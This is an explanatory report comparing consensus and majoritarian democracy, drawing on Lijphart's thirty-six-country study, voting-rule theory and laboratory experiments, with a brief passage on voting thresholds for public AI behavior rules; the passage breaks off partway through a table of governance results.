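# Do consensus democracies outperform majoritarian democracies? The evidence, and what it implies for rules on AI behavior

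## What consensus and majoritarian democracy mean

Majoritarian and consensus democracy are two broad ways of organising representative government. Both rest on free elections and start from the idea that a majority should outrank a minority, but they differ over how much power a narrow majority should hold. A majoritarian democracy concentrates power in a bare majority, or often a plurality (the largest bloc of votes, even if it is less than half). A consensus democracy shares, disperses and limits power so that as many people as possible take part in decisions. In *Patterns of Democracy*, the political scientist Arend Lijphart (2012) placed thirty-six countries on scales running from one form to the other and concluded that the consensus democracies had the better record.

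Britain is the usual example of the majoritarian form. In the 2005 election the Labour Party won 35.2 percent of the vote and 355 of the 646 seats in the House of Commons. It governed alone, so the nearly two thirds of voters who had chosen other parties were represented in opposition but not in the cabinet. A cabinet with a disciplined majority can normally pass its bills. The House of Lords can delay most of them for a year but cannot stop them. Parliament can also change the constitution by an ordinary vote, because no single written document overrides its statutes.

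Switzerland is the clearest consensus case. Its executive, the Federal Council, has seven members, and from 1959 to 2003 the four largest parties divided the seats 2:2:2:1, roughly in line with their strength in the lower house. An informal rule gives French speakers, and frequently an Italian speaker, a place on the council. Parliament elects the councillors for four years and cannot remove them during that term, so neither branch dominates the other. A constitutional amendment needs a majority of voters nationwide and a majority in most of the cantons, the Swiss federal states. Small cantons that together have less than a fifth of the population can therefore block an amendment.

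Lijphart treats majority rule as the minimum that a democratic decision needs, and consensus institutions as ways of making the majority bigger, so "consensus" here does not mean unanimity. Neither Switzerland nor Britain fits its type perfectly, since Swiss courts cannot review federal laws and Britain gave its central bank control of interest rates in 1997.

### Ten measures and two scales

Lijphart's scales rest on ten institutional measures. Five of them make up what he calls the executives-parties dimension and five the federal-unitary dimension.

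| Measure | Majoritarian end | Consensus end |
|---|---|---|
| **Executives-parties dimension** | | |
| Cabinets | One party with a bare majority | Broad coalition of several parties |
| Executive and legislature | Executive dominates | Balance of power |
| Party system | Two parties | Many parties |
| Elections | Winner-take-all, disproportional | Proportional representation |
| Interest groups | Free competition among groups | Corporatism: coordinated bargaining between government, employers and unions |
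| **Federal-unitary dimension** | | |
| Levels of government | Unitary and centralised | Federal and decentralised |
| Legislature | One chamber | Two equally strong chambers, chosen differently |
| Constitution | Simple majority can amend it | Only an extraordinary majority can amend it |
| Judicial review | Legislature has the last word | Courts can strike down laws |
| Central bank | Depends on the executive | Independent |

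Some of these are easy to quantify. For party systems, Lijphart uses the effective number of parties, which weights each party by its size and equals one divided by the sum of the squared seat shares. Two equal parties give 2.0 and three equal parties give 3.0, while a parliament split 45, 45 and 10 percent gives about 2.4 because the third party is small. For elections, he uses an index of disproportionality, which is the square root of half the sum of the squared gaps between each party's vote share and seat share. Squaring makes a few large gaps count for more than many small ones. In *Australian Democracy*, Lijphart put Switzerland at 2.53 on this index and the United Kingdom at 10.33 for 1945 to 1996. Other measures, such as the strength of judicial review, depend more on a scholar's judgment.

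A count of parties and an index of bank independence are in different units, so Lijphart can't average them directly. He first converts each value into standard deviations from its measure's average. A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. If countries average three parties with a standard deviation of 1.5, a country with 4.5 parties scores +1. He then reverses signs where needed so that a high score points in the same direction on every measure, averages the five scores in each group, and rescales the result so one unit again equals one standard deviation.

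Rudy Andeweg's *Lijphart versus Lijphart* (2001) reprints some of the resulting scores on the executives-parties dimension for 1945 to 1996. Positive scores indicate consensus democracy. Switzerland scores +1.77, Ireland 0.01 and the United Kingdom −1.21, so the two model countries, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, are about three standard deviations apart.

Each country's scores are relative to those of the other countries. The United States appears to drift slightly towards the unitary end after 1980 because other countries moved the opposite way, although none of its own five federal-unitary measures changed. The five measures in each group also count equally, so readers cannot tell from a good result for "consensus democracy" whether coalitions, proportional elections or corporatism produced it.

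Lijphart uses two dimensions because, among the thirty-six countries, measures in the same group tend to go together, while measures in different groups mostly do not. Ignoring sign, the average correlation is 0.66 within the first group and 0.47 within the second, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Of the twenty-five pairs that combine a measure from each group, only one shows a statistically significant link. Lijphart explains the split as the difference between rivals sharing power in one cabinet and power being divided among separate bodies such as states, legislative chambers and courts. A country can do one without the other. Israel has broad coalitions and a fairly unitary state, while Canada has one-party cabinets and strong federalism. Later researchers have questioned how robust the two dimensions are. Lijphart's main claims about performance concern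 the first, so in this report "consensus democracy" means a high score on that dimension unless otherwise stated.

### The remedy for divided societies

Consociational democracy is an older idea of Lijphart's, and a narrower one. It means power-sharing among the organised groups of a divided society, groups that typically have their own parties, associations and media. Lijphart (1998), in *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, gives it four features:

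- a joint government that includes representatives of all the important rival groups
- as much autonomy for each group as possible
- proportionality in representation and public appointments
- a minority veto, formal or informal, over the most vital matters

The case for consensus democracy starts from a weakness in majority rule. Where people vote by religion or language and the groups differ in size, the smaller group can keep losing elections, and the winners' policies may be far from what it wants. In Northern Ireland, the party of the Protestant majority won every election and formed every government from 1921 to 1972. Elsewhere, majoritarians can fairly reply to complaints about exclusion that today's losers may win the next election and that, in a fairly homogeneous country, the winners' policies will not be far from what the losers wanted.

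Consociation is one of several options, even for such places. The political scientist Donald Horowitz (2014) contrasts it with centripetalism, an approach that keeps majority rule but uses elections designed to reward moderate politicians who build coalitions across ethnic lines. Both approaches are meant to get groups to share power, but consociation guarantees it while centripetalism relies on incentives.

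Consociational democracy and consensus democracy, both associated with Lijphart, are easy to confuse. He first used the terms "politics of accommodation", "consociational democracy" and "power-sharing". When he began comparing a large number of democracies, he found that he had to define his terms somewhat differently, and in 1984 he settled on "consensus democracy". The two ideas partly overlap. Andeweg matches the four consociational features to four of the ten consensus measures: oversized coalitions, proportional representation, federalism and an entrenched constitution. The consociational features also describe how leaders behave, while the consensus measures mostly describe institutions. In a 1989 line quoted in reading notes on adambrown.info, Lijphart calls consociationalism "the stronger medicine", since it requires the broad power-sharing that consensus institutions only encourage.

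Evidence for consensus democracy is therefore not automatically evidence for consociational democracy, largely because of which countries were studied. Lijphart names eleven places whose leaders set up consociational systems, from Canada in 1840 to South Africa in 1994. Six of them (Lebanon, Malaysia, Colombia, Cyprus, Czechoslovakia and South Africa) are missing from the thirty-six democracies in his 2012 comparison, which includes only countries with a couple of decades of unbroken democracy. That rule leaves out places where power-sharing collapsed along with democracy. The sample also includes countries such as Denmark, which scores +1.25 on the executives-parties dimension but has no ethnic or religious blocs holding vetoes over each other, so its low inflation is poor evidence for how to design a constitution in Lebanon.

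The inference is just as weak in the other direction. Andeweg argues that where the main division runs between social groups, including all of them brings policy closer to what citizens want. Where it runs between citizens and the political elite, he thinks competition does more good, because an opposition has an interest in watching the government and telling voters what it finds. If all the large parties govern together, discontented voters may turn to parties that reject the system. Lijphart gave much the same warning in 1968. Andeweg shows that in the 1990s the populist right averaged 22 percent of the vote in Austria and 7.6 percent in Switzerland, but nothing in Britain, Spain or Greece. His argument about who needs inclusion seems stronger than this evidence for it. The table covers only twelve countries, and majoritarian France, at 14.2 percent, and the consensual Netherlands, at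 1.8 percent, break the pattern. Anger about immigration also drove some of the vote.

### What would count as performing better

The comparison covers three outcomes. The first is the quality of government, which researchers measure with expert ratings of corruption, the civil service and the like, and with economic results such as inflation and unemployment. The second is satisfaction and the treatment of minorities, meaning whether people who lose elections or belong to small groups still think the system works for them, and whether it treats them decently. The third is peace, meaning the absence of civil war, political killing and violent unrest.

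None of these outcomes is easy to measure. Governments control only part of what happens to an economy. Minorities differ so much from country to country that Lijphart uses the share of women in parliament as an indirect sign of how well minorities in general are represented. That share is easy to compare, but women are not a segregated or outvoted bloc in the way that Northern Ireland's Catholics were, and a parliament with many women could still ignore a linguistic minority. A settlement that stops a war may also produce a slow and corrupt government, so a finding about one outcome is weak evidence about the other two.

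### Reading the statistics

Most of the cross-country evidence comes from regressions. A regression fits a line through data, and the slope of that line, the **regression coefficient**, is the average change in the outcome when the explanatory factor rises by one unit. In an analysis of 31 countries, Lijphart found a coefficient of −0.412 for the effect of electoral proportionality on annual inflation between 1980 and 1993, meaning that each extra percentage point of proportionality went with 0.412 points less inflation. Typical proportional and non-proportional systems stood about ten points apart, so the estimated difference in inflation between them was roughly 4.1 points a year. When the explanatory factor is a consensus score, one unit is one standard deviation, and doubling the coefficient gives the approximate gap in the outcome between an average consensus democracy and an average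 majoritarian one.

A **control variable** is a factor that the researcher holds constant to compare like with like. Rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways besides their elections. In the same analysis, two of the three coefficients for economic growth were slightly negative, but all three became positive when Lijphart controlled for economic development and population. But researchers can only control for factors that have been measured. Lijphart suggests that a community-minded culture might produce both consensus institutions and generous welfare policies, in which case copying the institutions alone might achieve little.

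An **outlier** is a case so extreme that it can pull the fitted line towards itself. Israel's inflation, for example, reached almost 400 percent in 1984. With around thirty countries in the sample, keeping or dropping Israel can change the answer, and there are reasonable arguments for doing either.

A significance test gives the probability of seeing a relationship at least as strong as the one observed if none existed. A **two-tailed test** counts such results in both directions, while a **one-tailed test** counts only those in the direction the researcher predicted, which halves the probability when the result points that way. Lijphart found that proportional systems had lower unemployment, based on thirteen countries. The one-tailed probability is about 9 percent, which is under the lenient 10 percent threshold he uses, but the two-tailed probability is about 18 percent. A one-tailed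 test is defensible if the researcher would have treated the opposite result as no result, but here the conventional view predicted the opposite result, that majoritarian systems would do better.

**Reverse causation** means that the outcome, or the expectation of it, influenced the choice of institution. Lijphart notes that leaders made most of the eleven consociational settlements amid great tension and actual or threatened violence. A simple comparison would then find power-sharing and violence together, and could make it look as if power-sharing caused the violence. The bias can also favor power-sharing, if leaders agree to it mainly where they already expect peace to last.

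One way around this is to use an **instrumental variable**, a factor that pushes countries towards one institution but affects the outcome through no other route. Suppose that former British colonies were one standard deviation closer to the majoritarian end than other countries, and had inflation one point higher. If colonial history affected inflation only through the form of democracy, dividing the inflation gap by the institutional gap would give the institution's effect, which is one point per standard deviation. British heritage does predict majoritarian institutions fairly well. But colonial rule also left behind courts, schools and trade links, any of which could affect prices, so it is doubtful that colonial history affects inflation through no other route. No test on the data can fully settle this, so the study's credibility depends on how well it argues that the condition holds.

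The choice between the two forms also arises for artificial intelligence. AI behavior rules are written principles or defaults for how an AI system should act, and at present developers mostly write them themselves. A public process that took over some of this work would have to decide how much agreement a rule needs, and from whom, to become binding. If 60 percent of participants favored a rule on how an AI system discusses religion, but only 20 percent of one religious minority did, the rule would pass under simple majority rule and fail under a supermajority rule requiring two thirds. It would also fail under cross-group consent, which requires sufficient support within each group whatever the total. Belgium, for example, requires majorities of both Dutch-speaking and French-speaking legislators for certain laws. When a proposed rule fails, something else stays in force, perhaps the developer's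 existing default, so a failed vote favors whoever wrote that fallback.

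## What theory and laboratory experiments say about decision rules

Most formal work on majority and consensus compares decision rules, meaning how many votes a proposal needs, rather than whole political systems. The two are only loosely linked. Lijphart classes Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands as consensus democracies, yet their parliaments come close to pure majority rule when they vote on laws. The political scientist Anthony McGann (2002), in *The tyranny of the super majority*, thinks consensus democracy and majority rule go together because proportional elections usually leave no party with a majority and so force parties to assemble one. Arguments for majority voting inside a parliament, or against unanimity, are therefore not automatically arguments for one-party government on the British model over coalition cabinets.

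### The case for a bare majority

In 1896 the American political scientist A. Lawrence Lowell called it an "axiom" that effective policy-making needs a one-party majority cabinet. In *Effective Government and Policy-Making*, a chapter of *Patterns of Democracy*, Lijphart (2012) grants that it is plausible that a narrow majority holding all the power can decide quickly and keep its policies consistent with one another. But he complains that people long accepted this prediction about cabinets without much testing because the logic looked so strong.

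The mathematical case is on firmer ground, though it covers less. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets three conditions:

- Anonymity: if two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: neither option has a head start, so if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if the vote is tied and one voter moves towards an option, that option wins.

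The proof is short. Anonymity implies that only the number of votes on each side can matter. Neutrality implies that equal numbers must produce a tie. Positive responsiveness implies that one extra vote breaks the tie, and that more votes for the same side cannot undo the win. A two-thirds rule violates neutrality because the status quo survives with just over a third of the votes. Someone who thinks basic rights should be harder to remove than to keep can reject neutrality, and the proof doesn't show that they would be wrong.

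Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor gave a different argument for majority rule in 1969. They imagined a voter who doesn't know which issues will come up and wants the group's decision to match their own vote as often as possible. Majority rule gives that voter the best chance of a match. On a committee of nine where every member is equally likely to vote yes or no, a member gets the result they voted for about 64 percent of the time under simple majority, 61 percent if a proposal needs six votes and barely 50 percent under unanimity. The argument depends on treating an unwanted policy as exactly as bad as missing out on a wanted one.

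Even so, many people would accept losing a little more often in return for protection against a hostile majority. McGann argues that supermajority rules often fail to provide this. They protect whichever minority likes the status quo. Suppose eight voters form three camps, with three voters at position A, three at B and two at C, and each camp wants policy as close as possible to its own position. If a proposal needs five votes, any two camps can pass it, so C has as much bargaining power as A or B. If it needs six, only A and B together can pass it, and C loses all its influence. If it needs seven, a policy between the three positions can never change, and whoever had influence when the policy took effect keeps getting their way.

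McGann also proves more generally that raising the required number of votes can worsen, but never improve, the worst outcome a given voter could be stuck with. A voter is stuck with an outcome when no coalition that includes them has enough votes to replace it. Majority rule is therefore the safest choice for someone who doesn't yet know what their interests will be and who cares most about the worst case. A minority also can't count on the status quo continuing to suit it. For example, an unchanged privacy law has very different effects once computers are everywhere, and a supermajority rule makes that law hard to amend.

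This argument depends on shifting majorities. An excluded party can break up the governing coalition by offering one of its members a better deal, and that threat gives the coalition a reason to treat outsiders decently. But if the same 60 percent vote together on everything, the other 40 percent have nobody to make an offer to. Northern Ireland's Catholics were in roughly that position for fifty years. A veto would at least have let them stop new laws, though not repeal old ones. McGann accepts that there is probably no satisfactory answer when a majority and a minority both regard the same issue as vital.

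Whether a safeguard helps a minority depends on the safeguard and the minority. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, points out that the US Bill of Rights protects individuals, consociational rules often protect ethnic or religious groups, and the Senate filibuster protects whichever side is in the minority in the legislature. Robert Dahl, whom McGann cites, argued that Americans had used devices like the filibuster far more often to block the extension of basic rights, especially civil rights in the South, than to defend them.

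### The case for wider agreement

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, makes the classic argument for requiring more than a majority. It distinguishes two costs. **External costs** are the harms that a group's decisions impose on members who didn't want them. **Decision costs** are the time, effort and bargaining needed to agree. As the required share of votes rises, external costs fall, reaching zero at unanimity, while decision costs rise. The best rule minimises the sum of the two, and it can differ between kinds of decision.

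Unanimity seems less extreme in this framework than it first sounds. Suppose a dam would earn farmers 100 and cost villagers 20. The villagers would veto the dam if they got nothing in return, but if the farmers paid them 30, both groups would gain. Miller and Vanberg point out in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* that some such deal is possible in principle for any project whose total benefits exceed its costs. In practice, the villagers might hold out for 90, and the building season could pass while the two groups argue.

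If losers aren't compensated, the right threshold depends on how much they lose relative to what winners gain. If each supporter of a proposal gains *b* and each opponent loses *c*, the total gain is positive only when the share of supporters is above *c*/(*b* + *c*). The Rae-Taylor result assumes equal stakes, which put the threshold at one half. If losing hurts twice as much as winning helps, the threshold is two thirds, and if it hurts nine times as much, 90 percent. This is a reason to require a higher threshold for changing people's basic rights than for changing parking rules. When a group badly needs a change that would harm everyone else only slightly, the formula gives a threshold below one half. Rae made a related objection to Buchanan and Tullock, that doing nothing is also a decision, because if people disagree and the fallback takes effect, someone is living under a policy they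 didn't consent to.

Lijphart's arguments for consensus are mostly about the quality of decisions over time. He cites S. E. Finer, who argued in 1975 that managing an economy takes a steady hand more than a strong one. When two parties alternate in full control, each may reverse the other's economic policy, so the consistency that Lowell expected within one government may not last from one government to the next. Lijphart adds that fast decisions can be bad ones, such as the British poll tax of the 1980s, a local tax that he thinks a slower debate would probably have stopped. He also expects policies with broad support to be easier to carry out. He judges these arguments "at least slightly stronger" than the case for speed, but describes the evidence from earlier studies as mixed.

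Sharing power also gives parties less to fear from losing an election, because they can expect to keep some influence. McGann notes that in the small European democracies, parties outside the government still have influence through parliamentary committees and consultative councils. But this makes it harder for voters to remove any party from power completely.

Another drawback of steadiness, which George Tsebelis set out in *Veto Players* (2002), is that a gridlocked system preserves disastrous policies as well as good ones. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary for a change in policy. Tsebelis's central claim is that policy becomes harder to change as veto players become more numerous and further apart, but that their positions matter more than their number. Suppose the current policy is at 8 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and two veto players are at 3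 and 7. Both would accept a move to 7. Adding a third at 5 makes no difference, because that player would accept the move too. A third at 9 would block it, because 8 is closer to what that player wants. A broad coalition of moderates may therefore be able to change policy when a small coalition of extremes cannot.

Donald Horowitz objects that consociational guarantees can discourage compromise. If the rules guarantee each ethnic group seats and a veto, a politician can win office by appealing to one group alone. Rivals can then accuse any leader who compromises of selling out, and the leaders who reach the cabinet may be the ones least willing to bargain. This objection is sound, but it applies more to consociational guarantees than to proportional elections in general. Horowitz prefers centripetal elections, which can make candidates depend on second-choice votes from other groups. However,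 those votes reward moderation only where voters from different groups share a constituency, and in many divided countries they live apart.

### Nine members and three rules

A nine-member committee illustrates the trade-off. Each member approves a given proposal with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that all nine approve is 0.7⁹, or about 0.04. The chance that at least six approve is 0.73, and the chance that at least five approve is 0.90. The table compares these results with two cases in which opinions are correlated.

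| Chance that a proposal passes | Independent opinions | All nine think alike on half of proposals | Two solid blocs, of five and four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (5 of 9) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Six of nine | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Unanimity | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

In the middle case, members share a single opinion on half of all proposals and judge the rest independently. Unanimity is then about nine times more likely to produce a decision than if they judged every proposal independently. Multiplying members' probabilities of agreeing as if they were independent therefore makes unanimity look much worse than it would be among people who share information or values.

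The last case is closer to a divided society. The nine members form blocs of five and four, and each bloc votes as one and approves with probability 0.7. Under simple majority, the bloc of five decides every vote. Requiring six votes gives the smaller bloc a veto, so a proposal passes only when both blocs approve, which happens 49 percent of the time. Requiring unanimity changes nothing further.

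These calculations leave out bargaining. If the proposer can amend the text until each member approves with probability 0.95, unanimity succeeds 63 percent of the time even with independent opinions. If members instead use the veto to hold out for concessions and approval drops to 0.6, unanimity succeeds 1 percent of the time, while simple majority still succeeds 73 percent of the time. We can't tell from arithmetic alone whether bargaining would raise or lower approval. A high passage rate also means little by itself, because it includes bad proposals.

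### Bargaining over money

In an experiment, a researcher can give similar people different voting rules, keep everything else the same, and attribute the difference in results to the rule. Comparisons between countries can't isolate the effect of a rule nearly as well. But the participants in experiments are usually strangers with no parties, no shared history and little prospect of meeting again. Horowitz's objection, for instance, can't be tested in a laboratory where nobody has followers to answer to.

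In a laboratory experiment by Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg, 48 Oxford students bargained in groups of three over £20. Each member proposed a split, everyone voted on all three proposals, and a computer picked one at random to count. If that proposal failed, the money shrank by 10 percent and the group tried again. Half of the participants needed two of the three votes to pass a proposal, and the other half needed all three. The researchers shuffled the groups after each of fifteen paid periods so that nobody could develop a grudge or a reputation.

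Standard theory predicts no delay under either rule. If a proposal fails, the players divide 90 percent of the original sum in the next round, and each can expect a third of that, or 30 percent. They should therefore accept an offer of 30 percent, or slightly more, at once. In the experiment, 87 percent of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 70 percent under unanimity. Part of the gap arises because unanimity requires three people to agree and majority rule only two. But individuals were also more likely to reject low offers under unanimity. When offered about 30 percent, where theory predicts indifference, participants refused 64 percent of the time under unanimity and 48 percent under majority rule. For offers above 31 percent, the rule made no detectable difference.

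Miller and Vanberg think members accept offers more readily under majority rule because they fear exclusion, since a member who turns down an offer may get nothing next time. The fear was realistic. In the last ten periods, more than three quarters of majority-rule proposals gave one member nothing, whereas almost every proposal under unanimity gave each member at least 30 percent. The experiment therefore showed both of Buchanan and Tullock's costs, but the loss from exclusion was much larger than the loss from delay. With a 10 percent penalty for each failure, first-round rejections would cost a group about 3 percent of the money on average under unanimity and 1.3 percent under majority rule, while an excluded member lost everything. That balance would shift if delay did more damage, as it does in a war or a banking crisis. The statistical evidence for the overall gap in delay is fairly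 thin (a p-value of about 0.04), and Miller and Vanberg warn that their test may overstate it because it treats votes by the same people as independent.

Later experiments supported the basic finding. Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found more delay under unanimity in both small and large groups. The gap did not widen as groups grew, although Buchanan and Tullock had expected it to. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, participants could talk before anyone made a proposal, but each second of talk raised the chance that the game would end with no deal. Groups under unanimity still talked longer.

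Majority rule can also lead a group to settle too early when the sum on offer would grow if everyone waited. Hülya Eraslan and Antonio Merlo showed this theoretically in 2002, as *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* recounts. Someone in today's winning coalition has a reason to take the money now, because they may be left out tomorrow.

In the newest experiment, *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025), 17 groups of five people chose their own voting rules. Each member had a favorite point on a map-like grid. Before each of nine rounds, the group decided how many yes votes, from one to five, a common point would need. Members lost money for every unit of distance between the chosen point and their own, which represented external costs. The group also paid a fee for each vote the proposer collected, which represented decision costs.

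Participants broadly behaved as Buchanan and Tullock would expect, asking for more votes when a bad outcome was expensive and collecting votes was cheap. When collecting a vote cost 50 cents, raising the distance penalty from 10 to 50 cents per unit increased the average number of votes participants wanted from 2.78 to 3.66. When collecting a vote cost $2, the same change increased the average only from 2.18 to 2.31, so people seem to have bought protection only when it was cheap. No group chose unanimity, and groups with rules that required fewer votes earned more. The difference in earnings is partly a result of the design, because stricter rules meant paying more fees. A high group average can also hide a member who did badly.

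Earlier studies that Hoffer and Niederjohn review have mixed results on efficiency. Keith Dougherty and colleagues (2014) found that majority-rule groups were more likely to reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without hurting someone else. James Walker and colleagues (2000) found that when groups chose their own rule and members had similar interests, unanimity came closer to maximising the total payoff. In these experiments, too, failure to agree usually hurts everyone, whereas in politics it usually benefits someone, which is McGann's main objection to supermajorities.

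### Juries and private information

Many votes involve more than bargaining over how to divide something. They also have a right answer, and members hold different pieces of evidence about it, with juries as the standard example. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that requiring a unanimous verdict, which seems to protect the innocent, could make juries more likely to convict them.

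Their argument starts from the fact that a vote matters only when it changes the result. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, and six jurors each receive a private clue that is right 70 percent of the time. One juror's clue points to innocence. Under unanimity, this juror's vote matters only if the other five all vote to convict. If those five are following their clues, there are five clues for guilt and one for innocence, so guilt is about 97 percent likely and the juror should ignore their own clue and vote to convict. Since every juror can reason this way, a vote to convict is weaker evidence of guilt than it appears. In equilibrium, a juror whose clue points to innocence votes to convict 65 percent of the time. The jury then convicts an innocent defendant about 19 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent if four votes are enough to convict and jurors follow their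 clues.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested this with groups of three and six, under majority rule and unanimity, with and without a non-binding poll beforehand. Many participants did vote strategically under unanimity, choosing the equivalent of conviction when their own clue pointed the other way. But the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. Both results fit a model in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, a single vote to acquit blocks a conviction, even if the juror cast it by mistake. This protects innocent defendants but also lets more guilty ones go free.

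Strategic voting in these experiments appears to be robust. Participants normally know the exact odds, which real jurors do not. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, withheld the odds and still found that people voted differently under the two rules in the way strategic reasoning implies.

Discussion can make the choice of voting rule matter less. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen says that his model leaves out deliberation, and that the voting rule should stop mattering if jurors share everything they know. Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv tested a similar idea in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), comparing simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity, and varying whether group members wanted the same thing. Without discussion, the three rules produced clearly different decisions. When participants could talk first,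 they mostly revealed their private information, the decisions improved, and the differences between rules shrank considerably. This is among the more important results for real institutions, because almost all of them allow discussion. However, sharing information about colored balls in a laboratory is easier than sharing evidence with a political opponent who may use it at the next election.

Another flaw of plain unanimity is that a no vote kills a proposal whether the member has mild doubts or would be seriously harmed by it. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) analyses majority rule with veto power, under which a proposal passes if it has a majority and nobody uses a veto. A member with mild doubts can vote against the proposal and let the majority weigh the evidence, while a member facing serious harm can still stop it. The paper proves that this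 rule leaves everyone at least as well off as the usual forms of unanimity do, and some better off.

In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) tested the rule on human participants and found that it outperformed unanimity, as they had predicted. In a 2015 article for the World Economic Forum, they concluded that the path for reforming voting rules was "well defined". That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Their theory assumes a group that wants to change the status quo only if nobody loses by it, which excludes members who veto a harmless proposal to extract a favor. In Miller and Vanberg's experiment, students playing for real money were quite willing to hold out.

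### Who speaks

If discussion has such a large effect, it matters who takes part in it. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, asked whether the voting rule affects who takes part. Between 2007 and 2009 they put students and local residents into groups of five, with zero to five women in each, and rolled dice to assign each group to majority rule or unanimity. The groups had to agree on the fairest way to redistribute money that their members would earn later in the session. The researchers measured how much each person spoke and how influential the others thought they were.

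In most groups women spoke less than their share of the members, but the gap disappeared in groups with few women that decided by unanimity. According to BYU, the lead author's university, unanimity made the most difference to women when men outnumbered them. A companion study, *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, by Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, examined interruptions. Under majority rule, women in groups with few women received more negative interruptions than positive ones, and both they and others came to see them as less influential. Under unanimity, they received more positive interruptions than negative ones.

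The likely explanation is that members cannot ignore anyone when a decision must be unanimous. That fits the bargaining results, in which members who got nothing from proposers under majority rule received close to a third under unanimity. Feddersen, however, doubted that unanimity encourages discussion as much as people assume. Both could be right, since a rule can spread speaking time more evenly without making people more candid. Karpowitz and colleagues studied speech and perceived influence rather than whose preferences won, so their results do not show that the women got more of what they wanted.

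Unanimity also does not favor women as such. Karpowitz and colleagues expected it to help whichever sex was outnumbered, so a lone man in a group of women would speak more under unanimity too. The gap between men's and women's share of speech also closed under majority rule when women were numerous. Someone who wanted women to speak as much as men would choose unanimity for a committee with one woman and majority rule for a committee with four.

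## Lijphart's comparison of thirty-six democracies

Researchers can randomly assign committees to vote by unanimity, but they can't randomly assign countries a system of government, so Lijphart compared the records of existing democracies. He did this first in the 1999 edition of *Patterns of Democracy* and again in the 2012 edition. Bernauer and Vatter write in *Power concentration and power diffusion* that the second edition largely kept the approach of the first and updated the data. The results below are from 2012 unless another date is given.

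### How the comparison works

Lijphart chose countries that had at least a quarter of a million people and had been continuously democratic since 1989 or earlier. He judged whether a country was democratic mostly by Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties, but he kept three borderline cases (India, Argentina, and Trinidad and Tobago). Twenty of the thirty-six have been democracies since the 1940s, and all twenty are rich and, except for Japan, Western. The other sixteen are more varied and include Botswana, Costa Rica, Jamaica, Mauritius and South Korea. Twenty-five other democracies, including Mexico, Poland and South Africa, were too new to qualify.

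The explanatory variable is each country's average score on the executives-parties dimension for 1981 to 2010, since most of the outcome data begin in the 1980s or later. Switzerland has the highest score, 1.67, followed by Finland at 1.48. Botswana (−1.62), Jamaica (−1.56) and the United Kingdom (−1.48) are at the majoritarian end. A thirty-year average can hide large changes within a country. New Zealand had close to pure majoritarian government until its first proportional election in 1996, but its average of −0.17 looks like that of a mixed system.

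Every regression controls for population and for the human development index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. Lijphart uses the logarithm of population so that equal ratios count as equal steps. Without it, India, which has about 4,500 times as many people as Barbados, would outweigh the other countries.

When analyzing violence, he adds a third control, the depth of a country's social divisions. Using his own judgment, he sorts the countries into eight "plural" societies such as Belgium and India, nine "semiplural" ones such as Germany, and nineteen "nonplural" ones such as Japan. He prefers this classification to a count of ethnic groups because a count ignores how deep a division is. Northern Ireland and the Netherlands both have Protestants and Catholics, for example, but the division matters far more in Northern Ireland.

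He also excludes the five countries with fewer than half a million people from most of the economic comparisons, because events abroad can easily disrupt a tiny economy, and he drops extreme outliers from particular regressions. He again uses one-tailed tests with a 10 percent significance threshold. His working hypothesis was that consensus democracies would do better, but probably not by much.

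### From a coefficient to a gap

Lijphart doubles each coefficient to estimate the gap between an average consensus democracy and an average majoritarian one. He reasons that the countries span nearly four standard deviations, so the middles of the consensus and majoritarian halves are about two standard deviations apart.

Government effectiveness is a rating of public services, the civil service and how well a government makes and carries out policy. Its coefficient is 0.123, so the estimated gap between the two types of democracy is about 0.25 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. That is small relative to the full scale, but the thirty-six countries occupy less than half of it, from −0.08 for Argentina to 2.10 for Denmark. The gap is a little larger than the one between France (1.59) and Spain (1.40). For inflation the coefficient is −1.477, which means almost 3 percentage points less inflation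 a year in the average consensus democracy. That is a big difference if it lasts, because prices go up by 22 percent in a decade at 2 percent inflation a year and by 63 percent at 5 percent.

Doubling slightly overstates the gaps. The nineteen countries with scores above zero average 0.84 and the seventeen below zero average −0.94, so the two groups are about 1.8 standard deviations apart. Using 1.8 instead of 2 reduces the gaps to about 0.22 for government effectiveness and 2.6 points for inflation.

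The uncertainty around each coefficient matters more than this. Lijphart reports a t-value for each one, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error (how much the estimate would typically vary by chance). With about thirty-six countries, a t-value of roughly 1.7 passes a one-tailed test at the 5 percent level. The coefficient for government effectiveness has a t-value of 1.75, so it only just passes.

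### Governing and the economy

The table gives all seventeen of Lijphart's measures of governance and economic management. The gap is twice the coefficient, and "better" or "worse" describes the average consensus democracy.

| Outcome | Coefficient | Estimated gap | Countries | Significance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness, 1996–2009 | 0.123 | 0.25 better | 36 | 5% |
| Regulatory quality, 1996–2009 | 0.066 | 0.13 better | 36 | None |
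| Rule of law, 1996–2009 | 0.152 | 0.30 better | 36 | 5% |
| Control of corruption, 1996–2009 | 0.182 | 0.36 better | 36 | 5% |
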